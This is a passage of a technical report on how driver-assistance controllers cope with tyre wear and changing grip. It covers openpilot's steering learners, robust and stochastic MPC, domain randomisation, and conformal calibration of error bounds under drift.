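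The code sets the smoothing time constant in step 6 to 50 s at first and raises it to 250 s as data accumulate. These figures are right only for 20 updates a second, but the program makes four, so the actual time constants appear to be about 250 and 1,250 s, equivalent to averaging windows of roughly 8 and 42 minutes. The estimate is quick enough to follow any normal rate of wear, and the stored values let it continue from drive to drive. It is far too slow to follow a wet patch, and the old pairs in the bins delay it further.

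Clipping protects the car from absurd estimates but also limits how much change the learner can follow. In the motorcycle tests described earlier, worn tyres needed 50% more steering torque for the same circle. An equal change in a car would lower the factor by a third, just beyond the 30% limit, although power steering may behave differently. The code does not reset the learner when someone fits new tyres. It reuses the saved values as long as the car model, default settings and version number match.

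### What to keep between drives

Another openpilot program estimates tyre stiffness, steering ratio and steering offset with a Kalman filter, but handles the end of a drive differently. It keeps the steering ratio and average offset for the next drive and resets stiffness to the default. According to *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, the stiffness estimate can fall in wet conditions and then be too low for the next drive, and the software has no way to detect this.

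Resetting the filter before each trip keeps estimates made in yesterday's rain from affecting today's driving, but it also erases any information about wear, so the filter has to estimate wear again on every trip.

The filter handles the steering offset better than it handles stiffness. It divides the offset into a slow part and a fast part, and keeps pulling the fast part towards zero by feeding in artificial measurements of zero. The sum of the two corrects the steering during the current drive, but only the slow part carries over to the next. A similar division might work for stiffness, with a slow part for wear and a fast part for rain, though the filter would need enough cornering to tell them apart.

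Offset is also easier to estimate than stiffness, because it affects the car even on a straight road. The *Steer Offset Estimator* in Autoware, another open-source driving system, uses a Kalman filter that compares the measured yaw rate with the rate expected from speed, wheelbase and steering angle. If the steering sensor reads zero but the car turns steadily on a level road, the sensor or the wheels are misaligned.

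Comma's filter deals with long straights by a trick. It repeatedly feeds its current stiffness estimate back in as a measurement with a large noise variance, R. The estimate stays where it is, but each false measurement shrinks the variance, P:

P ← P R / (P + R)

This step makes P level off at about sqrt(QR) instead of growing by Q in every cycle for as long as the road stays straight. According to the code's comments, the growing uncertainty had caused the estimates to change rapidly on long drives. The drawback is that P understates the uncertainty, since it is almost the same after an hour without evidence about the tyres as after ten minutes.

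### Learning the steering delay

Torque takes effect only after a delay, and torqued needs the length of that delay as an input. *openpilot 0.9.9* (June 2025) introduced lagd, a program that learns the delay while the car drives. The delay includes the computer's processing time, the steering motor's delay and the lag in the car's response, and it differs even between cars of the same model.

A controller that assumes the wrong steering delay can make a car weave. *Adaptive Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System* (2023) notes that steering lag often causes oscillation and sometimes instability. If a car swings left and right once every two seconds and each correction arrives half a second late, the correction for a leftward swing peaks as the car passes the centre moving right, and pushes it further. MPC can allow for the delay in its predictions, but the paper notes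 that this leaves it sensitive to model errors. Kennedy (2023), in *Adaptive Steering Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System*, therefore designs a controller for delays that are unknown and change over time.

The delay also affects what torqued learns. If the steering command rises and falls every five seconds and torqued misjudges the delay by 0.1 s, the fitted factor changes by less than 1%. But the points spread into a loop, because the car seems to respond differently on the way into a bend than on the way out. At a peak acceleration of 0.8 m/s², the loop extends about 0.1 m/s² above and below the line. Torqued would treat this spread as friction in the steering, so an error in the learned delay can cause an error in the learned friction.

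Comma first ran lagd in shadow mode, so the program computed the delay in customers' cars but the controller didn't use it. *0.10.0 Release* records that the company switched the learned value on two months later, in August 2025. A shadow test tries a learner on real cars, weather and drivers at little risk, but it can't show what happens once the estimate changes the steering, and with it the data for the next estimate. Two months is also too short for much tyre wear, since at 12,000 km a year the front tyres would have lost only about 0.2 mm of tread.

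Some cars cannot be described by a single steering delay. In steering tests that comma published in 2026, a Tesla Model Y closely followed a command that swung from side to side every two seconds, but a Kia EV6 could not turn its steering fast enough to keep up. A car with this limit lags more in quick manoeuvres than in gentle ones, so a delay learned in ordinary bends could be too short for a swerve.

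Both learners were still in development in 2026. *openpilot 0.11* extended torque control to more Toyota models, and in *locationd*, fredyshox (2026) proposed moving part of lagd's smoothing code into a shared file.

### Evidence from the road

Unlike experiments that swap tyres or change a number in a simulator, these programs run in cars whose tyres wear out over years. But comma has published little evidence of their benefit. *openpilot 0.9.0* explains why each car needs its own values but doesn't compare steering errors with and without torqued. *openpilot 0.10* reports that the learned delays converge reliably and that steering should be more accurate in some cars. A biased estimate can also converge, so convergence doesn't show that the learned delays are correct.

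A proper test would follow the same cars over the life of a set of tyres and replay their drives with the learned values frozen at an early date. If learning helps with wear, the frozen values should predict sideways acceleration less accurately the further the cars have driven. *commaSteeringControl*, comma's public data set, covers hundreds of car models and would be good for developing the method, but the test needs long histories of individual cars.

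Openpilot's newer steering test could directly measure how a car's response drifts if it were repeated every few thousand kilometres, on the same road and at similar temperatures. The software commands sideways accelerations of 0.5 m/s² in steps and up to 1 m/s² in a smooth weave, three times each, and records the car's response. The test runs at 32 and 48 km/h, below the speed at which torqued collects data, so testers would also have to check comma's assumption that speed makes no difference.

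Crash reports offer little evidence about the steering learners. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the American road-safety agency is examining five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11 others. Failing to stop for a vehicle ahead is a different problem from misjudging the steering by a few per cent.

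Comma also makes its driving policy less dependent on accurate estimates. *openpilot 0.11* describes simulated training that adds steering noise, varies the lag and makes the lag compensation differ from the actual lag. The policy therefore has to keep the car on course even when the learned delay is somewhat wrong.

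## Planning for a range of possible vehicles

A controller is robust if it behaves acceptably over a range of conditions without being changed, for example by staying on course when its estimate of the steering delay is wrong. Grip is harder to learn than delay because gentle driving reveals little of the tyre curve. Engineers therefore often design the controller to plan for many possible tyres at once instead of relying on one estimate of grip.

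Let Θ be the set of hidden conditions θ that the engineer considers possible. A robust MPC looks for commands u that satisfy

c(x_k, u_k, θ) ≤ 0 for every step k and every θ in Θ

where c ≤ 0 stands for a constraint such as staying on the road. If μ may be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the lowest value sets the speed for the 50 m bend, 18.5 m/s. Low grip is not always the worst case, though. In Tandy and colleagues' tests, vehicles tipped because their grip had risen, so a plan for a tall van may have to allow for both ends of the range. Five uncertain quantities, say front grip, rear grip, stiffness, mass and delay, already have 32 combinations of extremes, and the worst case need not be one of them.

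A fixed controller of this kind has no memory of how the tyres reached their current state, so swapping tyres or changing their parameters in a simulator is a fair test of it, provided that the new values match those of real wear.

### What caution costs

A wider set Θ makes the car slower. On a road where μ is really 0.9, the assumed value has these effects:

| Lowest μ in the plan | Speed in the 50 m bend | Loss of speed | Predicted stopping distance from 21 m/s |
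|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21.0 m/s | none | 25 m |
| 0.8 | 19.8 m/s | 6% | 28 m |
| 0.7 | 18.5 m/s | 12% | 32 m |
| 0.5 | 15.7 m/s | 25% | 45 m |
| 0.3 | 12.1 m/s | 42% | 75 m |

Planning for μ = 0.5 reduces the cornering speed in this bend by a quarter. On a motorway it may not reduce speed at all, because a bend of 700 m radius at 130 km/h needs only 1.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration and μ = 0.5 allows 4.9 m/s².

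Caution can even do harm in an emergency. Suppose an obstacle appears 35 m ahead of a car travelling at 21 m/s. The car's tyres have enough grip to stop it in 25 m, but a controller that plans for μ = 0.5 predicts a stopping distance of 45 m and may swerve into the next lane to avoid a collision that braking would have prevented.

### A tube around the planned path

Checking every possible vehicle in every cycle would take too long. Tube MPC plans a single path and surrounds it with a margin that is wide enough for all of them. Raković and Mayne, in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, treat linear systems with bounded disturbances. The general procedure has four steps:

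1. The optimiser plans a nominal path z with nominal commands v, as if there were no disturbances.
2. A feedback rule, u = v + K(x − z), steers the real car back whenever its state x departs from the nominal path.
3. The engineer calculates the largest error that can remain under this feedback. The region within that distance of the nominal path is the tube.
4. The optimiser keeps the nominal path at least that far from every limit.

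Suppose disturbances push the car sideways by at most 0.02 m per step, and feedback leaves 80% of the existing error. The error e then satisfies

next e ≤ 0.8 e + 0.02

Starting from zero, the bound rises to 0.02 m, 0.036 m and 0.049 m, and approaches 0.02 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 m. The tube therefore extends 0.1 m on each side, so a car with 0.85 m of free space on either side in its lane can plan to use 0.75 m of it. The bound follows the same geometric series as the earlier prediction errors, but feedback has brought the growth factor per step below 1, so the sum stays finite however long the drive.

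If worn tyres double the disturbance to 0.04 m, the tube widens to 0.2 m. Wear can also weaken the feedback, since a steering correction produces less force when the tyres are near their limit. If 90% of the error remains after each step instead of 80%, the tube widens to 0.4 m. Once the tyres saturate, the error may not shrink, in which case no finite tube exists. The nominal path must therefore leave both grip and road space for corrections.

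Raković and Mayne's optimisation is only slightly more complex than ordinary MPC, but it assumes a linear system, and a car near its limit of grip is far from linear. *Tube-based Guaranteed Cost Model Predictive Control Applied to Autonomous Driving* (2020) approximates the car as a linear system with bounded uncertainty and plans so that neither the front nor the rear tyres saturate.

Racing engineers in Munich chose this approach because they distrusted detailed tyre models. *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022) argues that models from test rigs seem more accurate than they are when the track surface or tyre temperature changes. The team instead treated the car as a point mass with a friction limit, and used robust MPC and fast feedback loops to handle the remaining error. They reported needing much less last-minute tuning when track conditions changed. *A Tube-MPC Approach to Autonomous Multi-Vehicle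 Racing on High-Speed Ovals*, by Wischnewski, Herrmann and colleagues, describes the robust controller for the full-size Dallara AV-21 race car. The software's documentation, *Tube-MPC*, notes that the method requires an uncertainty model as well as a vehicle model, so engineers can use a cruder tyre model but must know how large its errors can be.

A tube of constant width wastes grip at the start of the plan, when the car's position is still well known. Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, let the tube's size, σ, change along the predicted path:

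dσ/dt = −ρ σ + f(x, u)

constraint: h(x, u) + c σ ≤ 0

The rate ρ describes how quickly feedback brings neighbouring trajectories together, and f is the uncertainty that the current driving adds, which is greatest when the demands on the tyres are high. The optimiser can therefore shrink the tube by slowing the vehicle. Most of the calculation is done before the drive, so the median solving time rose only from 1.9 to 2.2 milliseconds.

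Bongard and colleagues allow for an error of 2.5% either way in peak tyre force, plus disturbances of up to 150 N. They kept the range narrow to avoid excessive caution. That range would not cover worn tyres in the wet, which had 19 to 33% less cornering grip in DEKRA's tests.

Their simulations went beyond the design range. On a model of the Yas Marina racetrack, they lowered B, C and D in the Magic Formula by 5% each, which reduces the initial slope by 14%, and applied a constant force of 200 N both lengthwise and sideways. The nominal controller overestimated the tyres' grip and exceeded the track and acceleration limits, while the robust controller drove more slowly and stayed within them. In a harder test, the simulator halved the maximum force of the rear tyres for part of the first corner. With the nominal controller, the car spun and did not recover. With the robust controller, it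 had entered the corner more slowly and regained control.

The robust controller probably coped because conservative approximations had made the tube wider than necessary. The mathematics does not guarantee this extra margin, and two simulated tests cannot establish how large it is.

### Constraints that hold with high probability

A tube has to contain even very unlikely disturbances. Stochastic MPC gives disturbances a probability distribution and requires each constraint to hold with a chosen probability:

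Pr(c(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

This is a chance constraint. With ε = 0.05, the planned path must satisfy it with 95% probability at every step. Vaskov, Quirynen and colleagues (2023), in *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn it into an ordinary constraint by adding a margin:

c(predicted mean) + ν s ≤ 0

Here, s is the standard deviation of c. If the errors are normally distributed, a probability of 95% requires ν = 1.64. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, requires ν = sqrt((1 − ε)/ε) = 4.36. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m in sideways position, the margins are 0.16 m and 0.44 m. Vaskov and colleagues use the smaller margin.

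The controller finds s by carrying a covariance matrix P along the planned path:

next P = F P Fᵀ + G Σ Gᵀ

F describes how the next state depends on the present one, G describes how it depends on friction, and Σ is the uncertainty of the friction estimate. Suppose the 0.02 m in the earlier example is the standard deviation of the disturbance instead of its upper limit. With F = 0.8, s settles at sqrt(0.0004 / (1 − 0.64)) = 0.033 m, and a 95% margin is 0.055 m, about half the width of the tube.

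That saving depends on the disturbances being independent from step to step, so that they partly cancel. Gusts and bumps may be nearly independent, but an error in μ caused by worn tread is the same at every step. A constant push of 0.02 m per step produces an error of 0.1 m, so if the standard deviation of the constant push is 0.02 m, s should be 0.1 m, three times what the formula gives.

The 95% also means something different when conditions change slowly, because the same cars can fail repeatedly. Suppose one car in twenty has tyres too worn for a certain plan in the rain. The plan is safe 95% of the time averaged over all the cars, but a car with worn tyres will run wide in every wet bend until its owner replaces them.

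Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, take the uncertainty from a Gaussian process. Their nominal model is a single-track car with a simplified Magic Formula, and the GP learns its errors in forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate. At each predicted step, the controller adds the GP's mean correction to the nominal motion and its variance to the uncertainty. It then shrinks the half-width of the track, r, to

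r − sqrt(q λ)

where λ is the largest variance of the predicted position in any direction, and q depends on the desired probability. The calculation treats every predicted distribution as normal. Hewing and colleagues note that stricter bounds exist but are very conservative and slow to compute, so they gave up strict guarantees for speed.

They tested the method on miniature race cars. The nominal controller drove 20 laps with some small collisions. They then trained the GP on 325 data points from these laps and drove 20 more:

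| | Nominal | With Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Best lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The cautious controller was also faster overall, because the nominal controller reached higher top speeds but then had trouble at the next slow corner. It was only mildly cautious, however. With q = 1, the margin is one standard deviation, and an ellipse of that size contains only 39% of a two-dimensional normal distribution. The controller also applied the margin to only the first 20 of its 30 planned steps. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the better mean prediction rather than the margin, and comparing the controller only with the nominal one cannot separate the two effects.

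The cars raced under much the same conditions throughout, so the experiment did not test drift. The margin is right only if the GP's variance matches the car's current errors, and old data do not ensure that it does.

A simulated underwater vehicle in the same paper began with no useful data and kept a wide margin during its first large manoeuvre. Its GP stored 30 measurements and replaced the oldest every half second, so its data covered only the last 15 seconds. A car using the same settings would have no cornering data left after a long straight, and would slow down more than it needed to for the next bend.

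### Caution that follows an estimate

Vaskov and colleagues combine a margin with an estimator that keeps updating its model of the tyres. A particle filter, similar to the one described earlier, estimates the car's motion and the tyre curve together, giving a mean curve and its uncertainty at each slip angle. The MPC uses the mean curve to make predictions and the uncertainty to set the margin. A plan needs little margin if it stays at slip angles the car has recently used, but more if it relies on untested ones, so the optimiser tends to avoid plans that rely on untested slip angles.

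Their simulated course, like that of Berntorp and colleagues, had nine double lane changes with the middle three on snow. The surface changed on a straight, and the estimator learned the new curve within about a second of the car beginning to turn. They ran the course 200 times at each of two speeds and varied the tyre parameters at random by up to 10% on asphalt and 20% on snow. The last column multiplies the distance beyond the road boundary by the time spent there.

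| Controller | Mean cost at 19 m/s | Mean cost at 22 m/s | Mean violation at 22 m/s, in metre-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns whole tyre curve, with margin | 0.94 | 2.19 | 0 |
| Learns whole tyre curve, no margin | 0.92 | 557 | 22 |
| Learns stiffness only, with margin | 1.25 | 2.72 | 0.002 |
| Learns stiffness only, no margin | 1.74 | 2.83 | 0.006 |
| Fixed snow tyre curve | 3.33 | 4.39 | 0.077 |
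| Given the true tyre curve | 0.71 | 1.68 | 0 |

At 19 m/s, neither version of the curve-learning controller left the road, and adding the margin raised the cost by 2%. At 22 m/s, the version without a margin lost stability. Its mean cost of 557 comes mostly from a few disastrous runs, one of which accounts for about two thirds of the total. A controller with fixed asphalt values again lost control on snow in every run.

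The stiffness-only controller needed the margin less because its errors happened to make it cautious. It fits a straight line to the tyre curve, so it underestimates the stiffness and plans for less force when the tyres begin to saturate.

It also limits sideways acceleration to 0.85 μg, taking μ to be proportional to the estimated stiffness, up to a maximum of 1. This distinguishes snow from asphalt, but it could fail with worn tyres, whose stiffness may rise while their wet grip falls. Vaskov and colleagues answer that on wet asphalt the stiffness estimate drops as the tyres saturate, which makes the limit conservative, but this protection comes only once the car is cornering hard.

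In CarSim, a more detailed vehicle simulator, the curve-learning controller reduced the cost from over 0.6 with fixed snow values to about 0.1. On a processor like those in production cars, one cycle of estimation and planning took at most 43 milliseconds, within the 50 available. The 200 runs sampled many different tyres, so they are good evidence about a range of vehicles, and the jump to snow tested recovery from an unexpected change. But no test involved gradual change. A car whose tread wears over months without hard cornering would not produce the large slip angles that helped the estimator learn so quickly.

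### A set that grows between measurements

A controller can narrow the set Θ as it collects data, which reduces the cost of caution. But if the car is changing, a value that it ruled out last month may be the true one today. Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty*, therefore enlarge the set at every step by the greatest possible drift before the new measurement reduces it. In simplified form:

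new set = (old set + greatest drift) ∩ (values that fit the new measurement) ∩ Ω

The symbol ∩ means that only values that are in every set remain, and Ω is a fixed outer range that always contains the true value.

Suppose μ was between 0.80 and 0.90 after the last drive and can change by at most 0.02 before the next. The enlarged set runs from 0.78 to 0.92. A hard bend then gives a reading of 0.80 with an error of at most 0.05, so μ must be between 0.75 and 0.85. The new set is the overlap, 0.78 to 0.85. Without the enlargement it would have been 0.80 to 0.85, which would have excluded the true value if μ had fallen from 0.805 to 0.79.

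This works well for tyre wear. If wear changes μ by at most 0.0001 an hour, 500 hours of straight motorway widen the set by only 0.05 at each end. It works badly for rain, because a limit that allows μ to fall by 0.3 in ten seconds would lower the bottom of the set from 0.80 to 0.3 after about 17 seconds on a straight road, and the car would have to take the next bend of 50 m radius at 12 m/s. An engineer could instead keep separate sets for dry and wet grip, each with a slow drift limit, and let the car switch to the wet set when the road gets wet.

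Bujarbaruah and colleagues also enlarge the set from step to step within each plan, so that later commands allow for future drift. They tested the method on a small unstable system with two state variables. Its unknown offset started at 0.49 and fell by 0.0395 per step, within the permitted 0.05. The robust controller never broke a constraint in 100 simulated runs. A stochastic version, which permitted violations with 40% probability, broke constraints in about 18% of cases and reduced the average value of the objective being minimised by 13%.

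This change was gradual, unlike the jump to snow, but much faster than tyre wear. The offset crossed nearly a quarter of its possible range within a single six-step plan, whereas tyre wear at the rate above would change μ by about one ten-millionth during a four-second driving plan.

### What a safety guarantee assumes

Bujarbaruah and colleagues prove recursive feasibility, meaning that if their optimisation problem has a solution at the start, it will have one at every later step. The proof reuses the previous plan. After the controller applies the first command, the rest of the plan is still valid because the new parameter set lies inside the one the controller had predicted. A fixed feedback rule then supplies a new last command. The plan must therefore end in a state from which this rule can satisfy the constraints for every value in Ω. For a car, that might mean ending the plan at a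 speed low enough for the worst tyres in the range.

The theorem depends on four premises:

1. The true vehicle lies within the assumed set.
2. Its parameters drift no faster than the assumed limit.
3. All other disturbances stay within known bounds.
4. The optimisation has a solution at the start, and the controller finds and applies it.

For a worn car, the most doubtful assumption is that the real car lies within the set. A range of 2.5% either way excludes most of the effect of wear on wet grip, and no range of μ is wide enough if the real tyre curve has a different shape, as on snow. If the set runs from 0.78 to 0.92 and a measurement in a hard bend gives 0.60 with an error of at most 0.05, no value of μ fits both, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The car should then slow down and return to the full range Ω. Months of gentle driving would never produce such a contradiction,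 even if the set were wrong, so the fact that the set stays non-empty is weak evidence that it contains the real car.

The limit on drift is easy to justify for tyre wear but impossible to justify for some other changes. *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) argues that adaptive control is practical only if the system changes more slowly than it responds to commands. Tyre wear easily meets this condition, but the sudden loss of grip on a patch of ice does not. Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee (2026), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction*, note that grip in racing differs between sections of track and between sets of tyres, so it can change suddenly when the car enters a new section or gets new tyres in a pit stop. A road car's controller would need a signal that the tyres had been changed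 so that it could widen the set of possible vehicles again.

Disturbances have no natural upper limit, since a stronger gust or a deeper pothole is always possible. The engineer has to pick a bound, and a large one widens the tube until the car can hardly use its lane. The disturbance also includes everything the model leaves out, and the model is likely to be least accurate when the tyres are close to saturation.

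The optimiser may have no solution to find if the car is already going too fast for the available grip. For example, no command will keep a car on its line if it enters the 50 m bend at 21 m/s and μ turns out to be 0.5. Vaskov and colleagues therefore use slack variables, which let the optimiser break constraints for a large penalty, because the controller would otherwise stop working. Bongard and colleagues do the same with the track and friction limits. Both controllers also save time by running only one round of optimisation per cycle, which gives an approximate solution. These choices are sensible for a car in a skid, but they mean that the controller strongly favours staying within the limits rather than guaranteeing it.

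### Training a policy on many simulated cars

A learned policy can also prepare for a range of vehicles. In domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulated car during training and look for the policy π with the best average performance J:

maximise, over π, the average of J(π, θ) for θ drawn from p(θ)

A robust MPC has to satisfy its constraints for every θ in the set, whereas this training rewards good results on average. If only 1% of the simulated drives have worn tyres on a wet road, a mistake made only in those drives affects the average a hundredth as much as the same mistake made in every drive. The distribution p(θ) therefore has to include dangerous conditions often enough for the policy to learn to handle them, and training doesn't prove that the policy has done so.

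Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how comma.ai trains openpilot's driving policy. Each simulated drive starts from a recording of a real one and repeats these steps:

1. The policy receives camera images and chooses a curvature and an acceleration.
2. A vehicle model calculates where the car would go. It includes effects such as vehicle dynamics, delayed steering and wind.
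3. A world model generates the image that the camera would see from there.
4. A planning network, which also receives a later part of the recording, predicts a path back to where the human driver ended up.
5. The vehicle model, run in reverse, converts that path into the action that the policy should have chosen, and the policy learns to imitate it.

The world model receives the car's position and orientation but not its commands, so engineers can change the simulated car without retraining the image generator. The separate vehicle model in VDD has the same advantage.

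Each simulated drive lasts less than nine seconds, far too short for tyres to wear. Keeping the tyres constant within a drive and varying them between drives is reasonable, because the policy uses only the last two seconds of images and could not track a year of wear anyway. The simulated range needs to include the behaviour of real worn tyres, especially in the wet. The simulator may also make errors look milder than they are. When Goff and colleagues forced the car half a metre off its path, the generated video showed a smaller deviation.

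According to *openpilot 0.10.3*, Comma later changed the many types of simulated noise used to train the policy so that they start from zero. Previously, a drive could begin with the car already off course. Training with the world model required this change. The policy now also trains on errors as they develop, although over seconds rather than months.

Goff and colleagues compared three policies in another simulator. The policy trained only to imitate recorded drives returned to a good position in its lane in 5 of 24 tests and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. A policy trained in the world model succeeded in all 24 lane-position tests and 19 of the 20 lane changes. A third, trained in a simpler simulator that shifts recorded images to new viewpoints, succeeded in all 44 tests. The imitation-only policy had predicted the path most accurately on recorded drives, so accuracy on old data was a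 poor guide to driving. These results demonstrate the value of training a policy to recover from its own errors. They do not isolate the effect of varying the vehicle, which would require a policy trained in the same simulator with a fixed car.

Comma also gave both simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 users for about two months. The world-model policy steered for 52% of the distance over 40,026 trips, compared with 48% over 47,047 trips for the other policy. The users' cars probably had tyres of many ages, so the trial covered a real range of vehicles. However, the figures are totals for the whole group, and drivers switch the system off for many reasons besides poor steering. Sorting the trips by tyre age and rainfall would come closer to testing whether the policy tolerates wear.

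## Whether error bounds stay valid as conditions drift

A planner that keeps the car 0.16 m from the edge of its lane relies on errors larger than that being rare. If they are rare on new tyres but become common on worn ones, the car will leave its lane more often than the plan allows. The width of the margin therefore matters less than whether anything adjusts it to match the car's real errors.

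An error bound is calibrated if it holds as often as its stated probability says it should. For example, a 90% region for the car's next position should contain the actual position 90% of the time. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) defines coverage as the probability that the region contains the true next state. A region as large as the whole map has perfect coverage but is useless, so Marques and Berenson also want small regions that are larger only where predictions are less certain.

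### Gaussian processes and ensembles on worn tyres

A Gaussian process gives every prediction a variance, which could be used to form such regions. With the kernel and noise settings fixed, however, that variance does not depend on the measured responses, as the earlier formula showed and *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) also notes.

Suppose a GP learns a correction to a nominal tyre model from 20 force measurements on new tyres, all at a slip angle of four degrees. The noise has a standard deviation of 100 N, and without data the GP's own standard deviation is 1,000 N. For repeated measurements at one input, the variance formula reduces to

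variance = 1 / (1/1000² + 20/100²) ≈ 500 N²

which is a standard deviation of 22 N. Once we add the measurement noise, the 90% range for the next reading is about 3,400 ± 170 N. If μ then falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the true force is 2,640 N, far outside a range that is exactly as wide as before.

Adding 20 readings from the worn tyres makes this worse. The mean moves to 3,020 N, which is wrong for both sets of tyres, and the variance halves because the GP now has twice as much data. Retuning the noise setting would help. The 40 readings scatter by about 390 N around their mean, so the 90% range would widen to about 650 N on either side. But retuning requires the car to have already cornered hard on the worn tyres.

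Gaussian processes (GPs) can be miscalibrated even without drift. In an example from *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023), a GP's interval was badly overconfident, containing less than 80% of the data, and was also needlessly wide far from the data.

Neural networks have no such formula, so engineers often train an ensemble, which is several copies of a network that start from different random weights. They use the spread of the copies' predictions as the uncertainty, since the copies should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that copies that converge to similar solutions have a narrow spread even when they are all wrong. Five networks trained on new tyres would all predict about 3,400 N at four degrees, whatever the tyres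 are like now. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that disagreement cannot reveal drift that affects every model identically.

Ensembles are better suited to covariate shift, though the results vary. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, the spread of the ensemble's predictions rose when the climate moved away from the training data. But in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the networks' predictions stayed close together while their errors grew.

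If the ensemble's input includes the car's recent motion as well as its present state, some concept drift shows up as an unusual input. *Agile Mobility with Rapid Online Adaptation via Meta-learning and Uncertainty-aware MPPI* (2024) uses this approach for racing cars, with the ensemble's spread indicating whether the recent history lies outside the training data. In a hard bend, worn tyres produce a smaller yaw rate for the same steering, a combination that may be missing from the training data, but on a motorway the histories would look normal despite the wear.

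### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction ignores the model's own estimate of its uncertainty and uses a record of its errors. It works with any model and any shape of error distribution:

1. Set aside some data that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the model's error on each item, such as the gap between predicted and measured force.
3. Sort the errors. For a 90% bound from 99 errors, take the 90th smallest.
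4. Use that value as the margin around every new prediction.

If the next error comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted by size. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, which gives the 90% guarantee.

"The same source" means that the data are exchangeable, so that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. Drift breaks this, because errors from worn tyres tend to belong near the top of the list. Suppose errors on new tyres follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 N, which gives a 90% bound of 164 N:

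| Sideways force lost since calibration | Errors within the bound |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 50 N | 86% |
| 100 N | 74% |
| 200 N | 36% |
| 760 N | Almost none |

The first 50 N would be hard to notice, since it takes a few hundred readings to tell 86% from 90%.

Consecutive errors within one drive also resemble each other, which breaks exchangeability even when the tyres haven't changed. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) deals with this by treating a whole planned trajectory as one item and its largest error as the score. Its proof still assumes that the calibration trajectories and the next one are exchangeable.

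Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, tested a similar method on a simulated vehicle that moved 5, 10, 15 or 20% more slowly than its nominal model predicted. For each speed loss, they drew 100 random planning problems, tried ten plans on each and recorded the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. The planner then kept the resulting margin from every obstacle. On 100 new problems, coverage exceeded the target at every level from 30% to 90%, and the vehicle completed its plans more often than with a planner that ignored the error. However, the planner with the margin found plans for fewer of the problems, because wide margins close off narrow gaps.

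Natraj and colleagues calibrated separately for each speed loss, so the vehicle never changed after calibration. In their equations, the slowdown does not affect the vehicle's heading, so its position error is the speed loss multiplied by the straight-line distance from the start. At a distance of 15 units, the error is 0.75 units for a 5% loss and 3 units for a 20% loss. If the loss grew from 5% to 20% after calibration, the error margin would be about a quarter of what the vehicle needed.

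Calibration data can also be too clean. In a robot test in *ELLIPSE* (2026), calibrating one of the predictors on clean demonstrations alone gave the smallest regions and the worst coverage. Calibrating a car's predictor only on recordings of new tyres on a dry test track could well have the same effect.

Giving more weight to relevant errors is one way to cope with a shift. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, use a version of conformal prediction with the guarantee

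coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Here α is the permitted miss rate, wᵢ is the weight of old error i, and dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of errors would change if that error swapped places with the new one. The method gives the most weight to errors at states and commands close to the planned ones, and uses the bound in an MPC that keeps adding new measurements.

In one simulation, a car drove entirely outside the region covered by its training data, where an extra effect steered it towards an obstacle. Its errors exceeded the bound at first, then gradually returned inside it as new measurements came in. They returned faster when the controller started with fewer old measurements, because the new ones had fewer to outweigh. When the simulation also altered the car's acceleration, the car failed in two of ten runs with an ordinary MPC, in one with a bound of the same size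 everywhere, and in none with a bound that depended on state and command.

In these tests, the car's response changed with its position, not over time. If the tyres had worn instead, old errors at the same speed and steering angle would have kept their full weight. Weighting errors by age would correct this but leave fewer useful measurements, the same trade-off as in choosing an averaging window.

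The guarantee also soon stops being useful. Srinivasan and colleagues allow a 10% chance of failure over a 15-step plan, or 0.67% per step. Their proof adds up these chances as the car replans, so the upper limit on the total chance of failure reaches 100% after 150 plans, or about 20 seconds at their computing speed.

### Correcting the bound after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeable data and let the bound respond to its own misses. Let α be the target miss rate and α(t) the rate that the method aims for at step t. If the outcome falls outside the region, err(t) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. After each outcome, the method calculates

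α(t+1) = α(t) + η (α − err(t))

A lower α(t) produces a wider region. With a 10% target miss rate and η = 0.01, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001, so these changes cancel out at nine hits per miss. When worn tyres cause more misses, the region widens until nine in ten outcomes fall inside it again, even if nobody has identified what changed.

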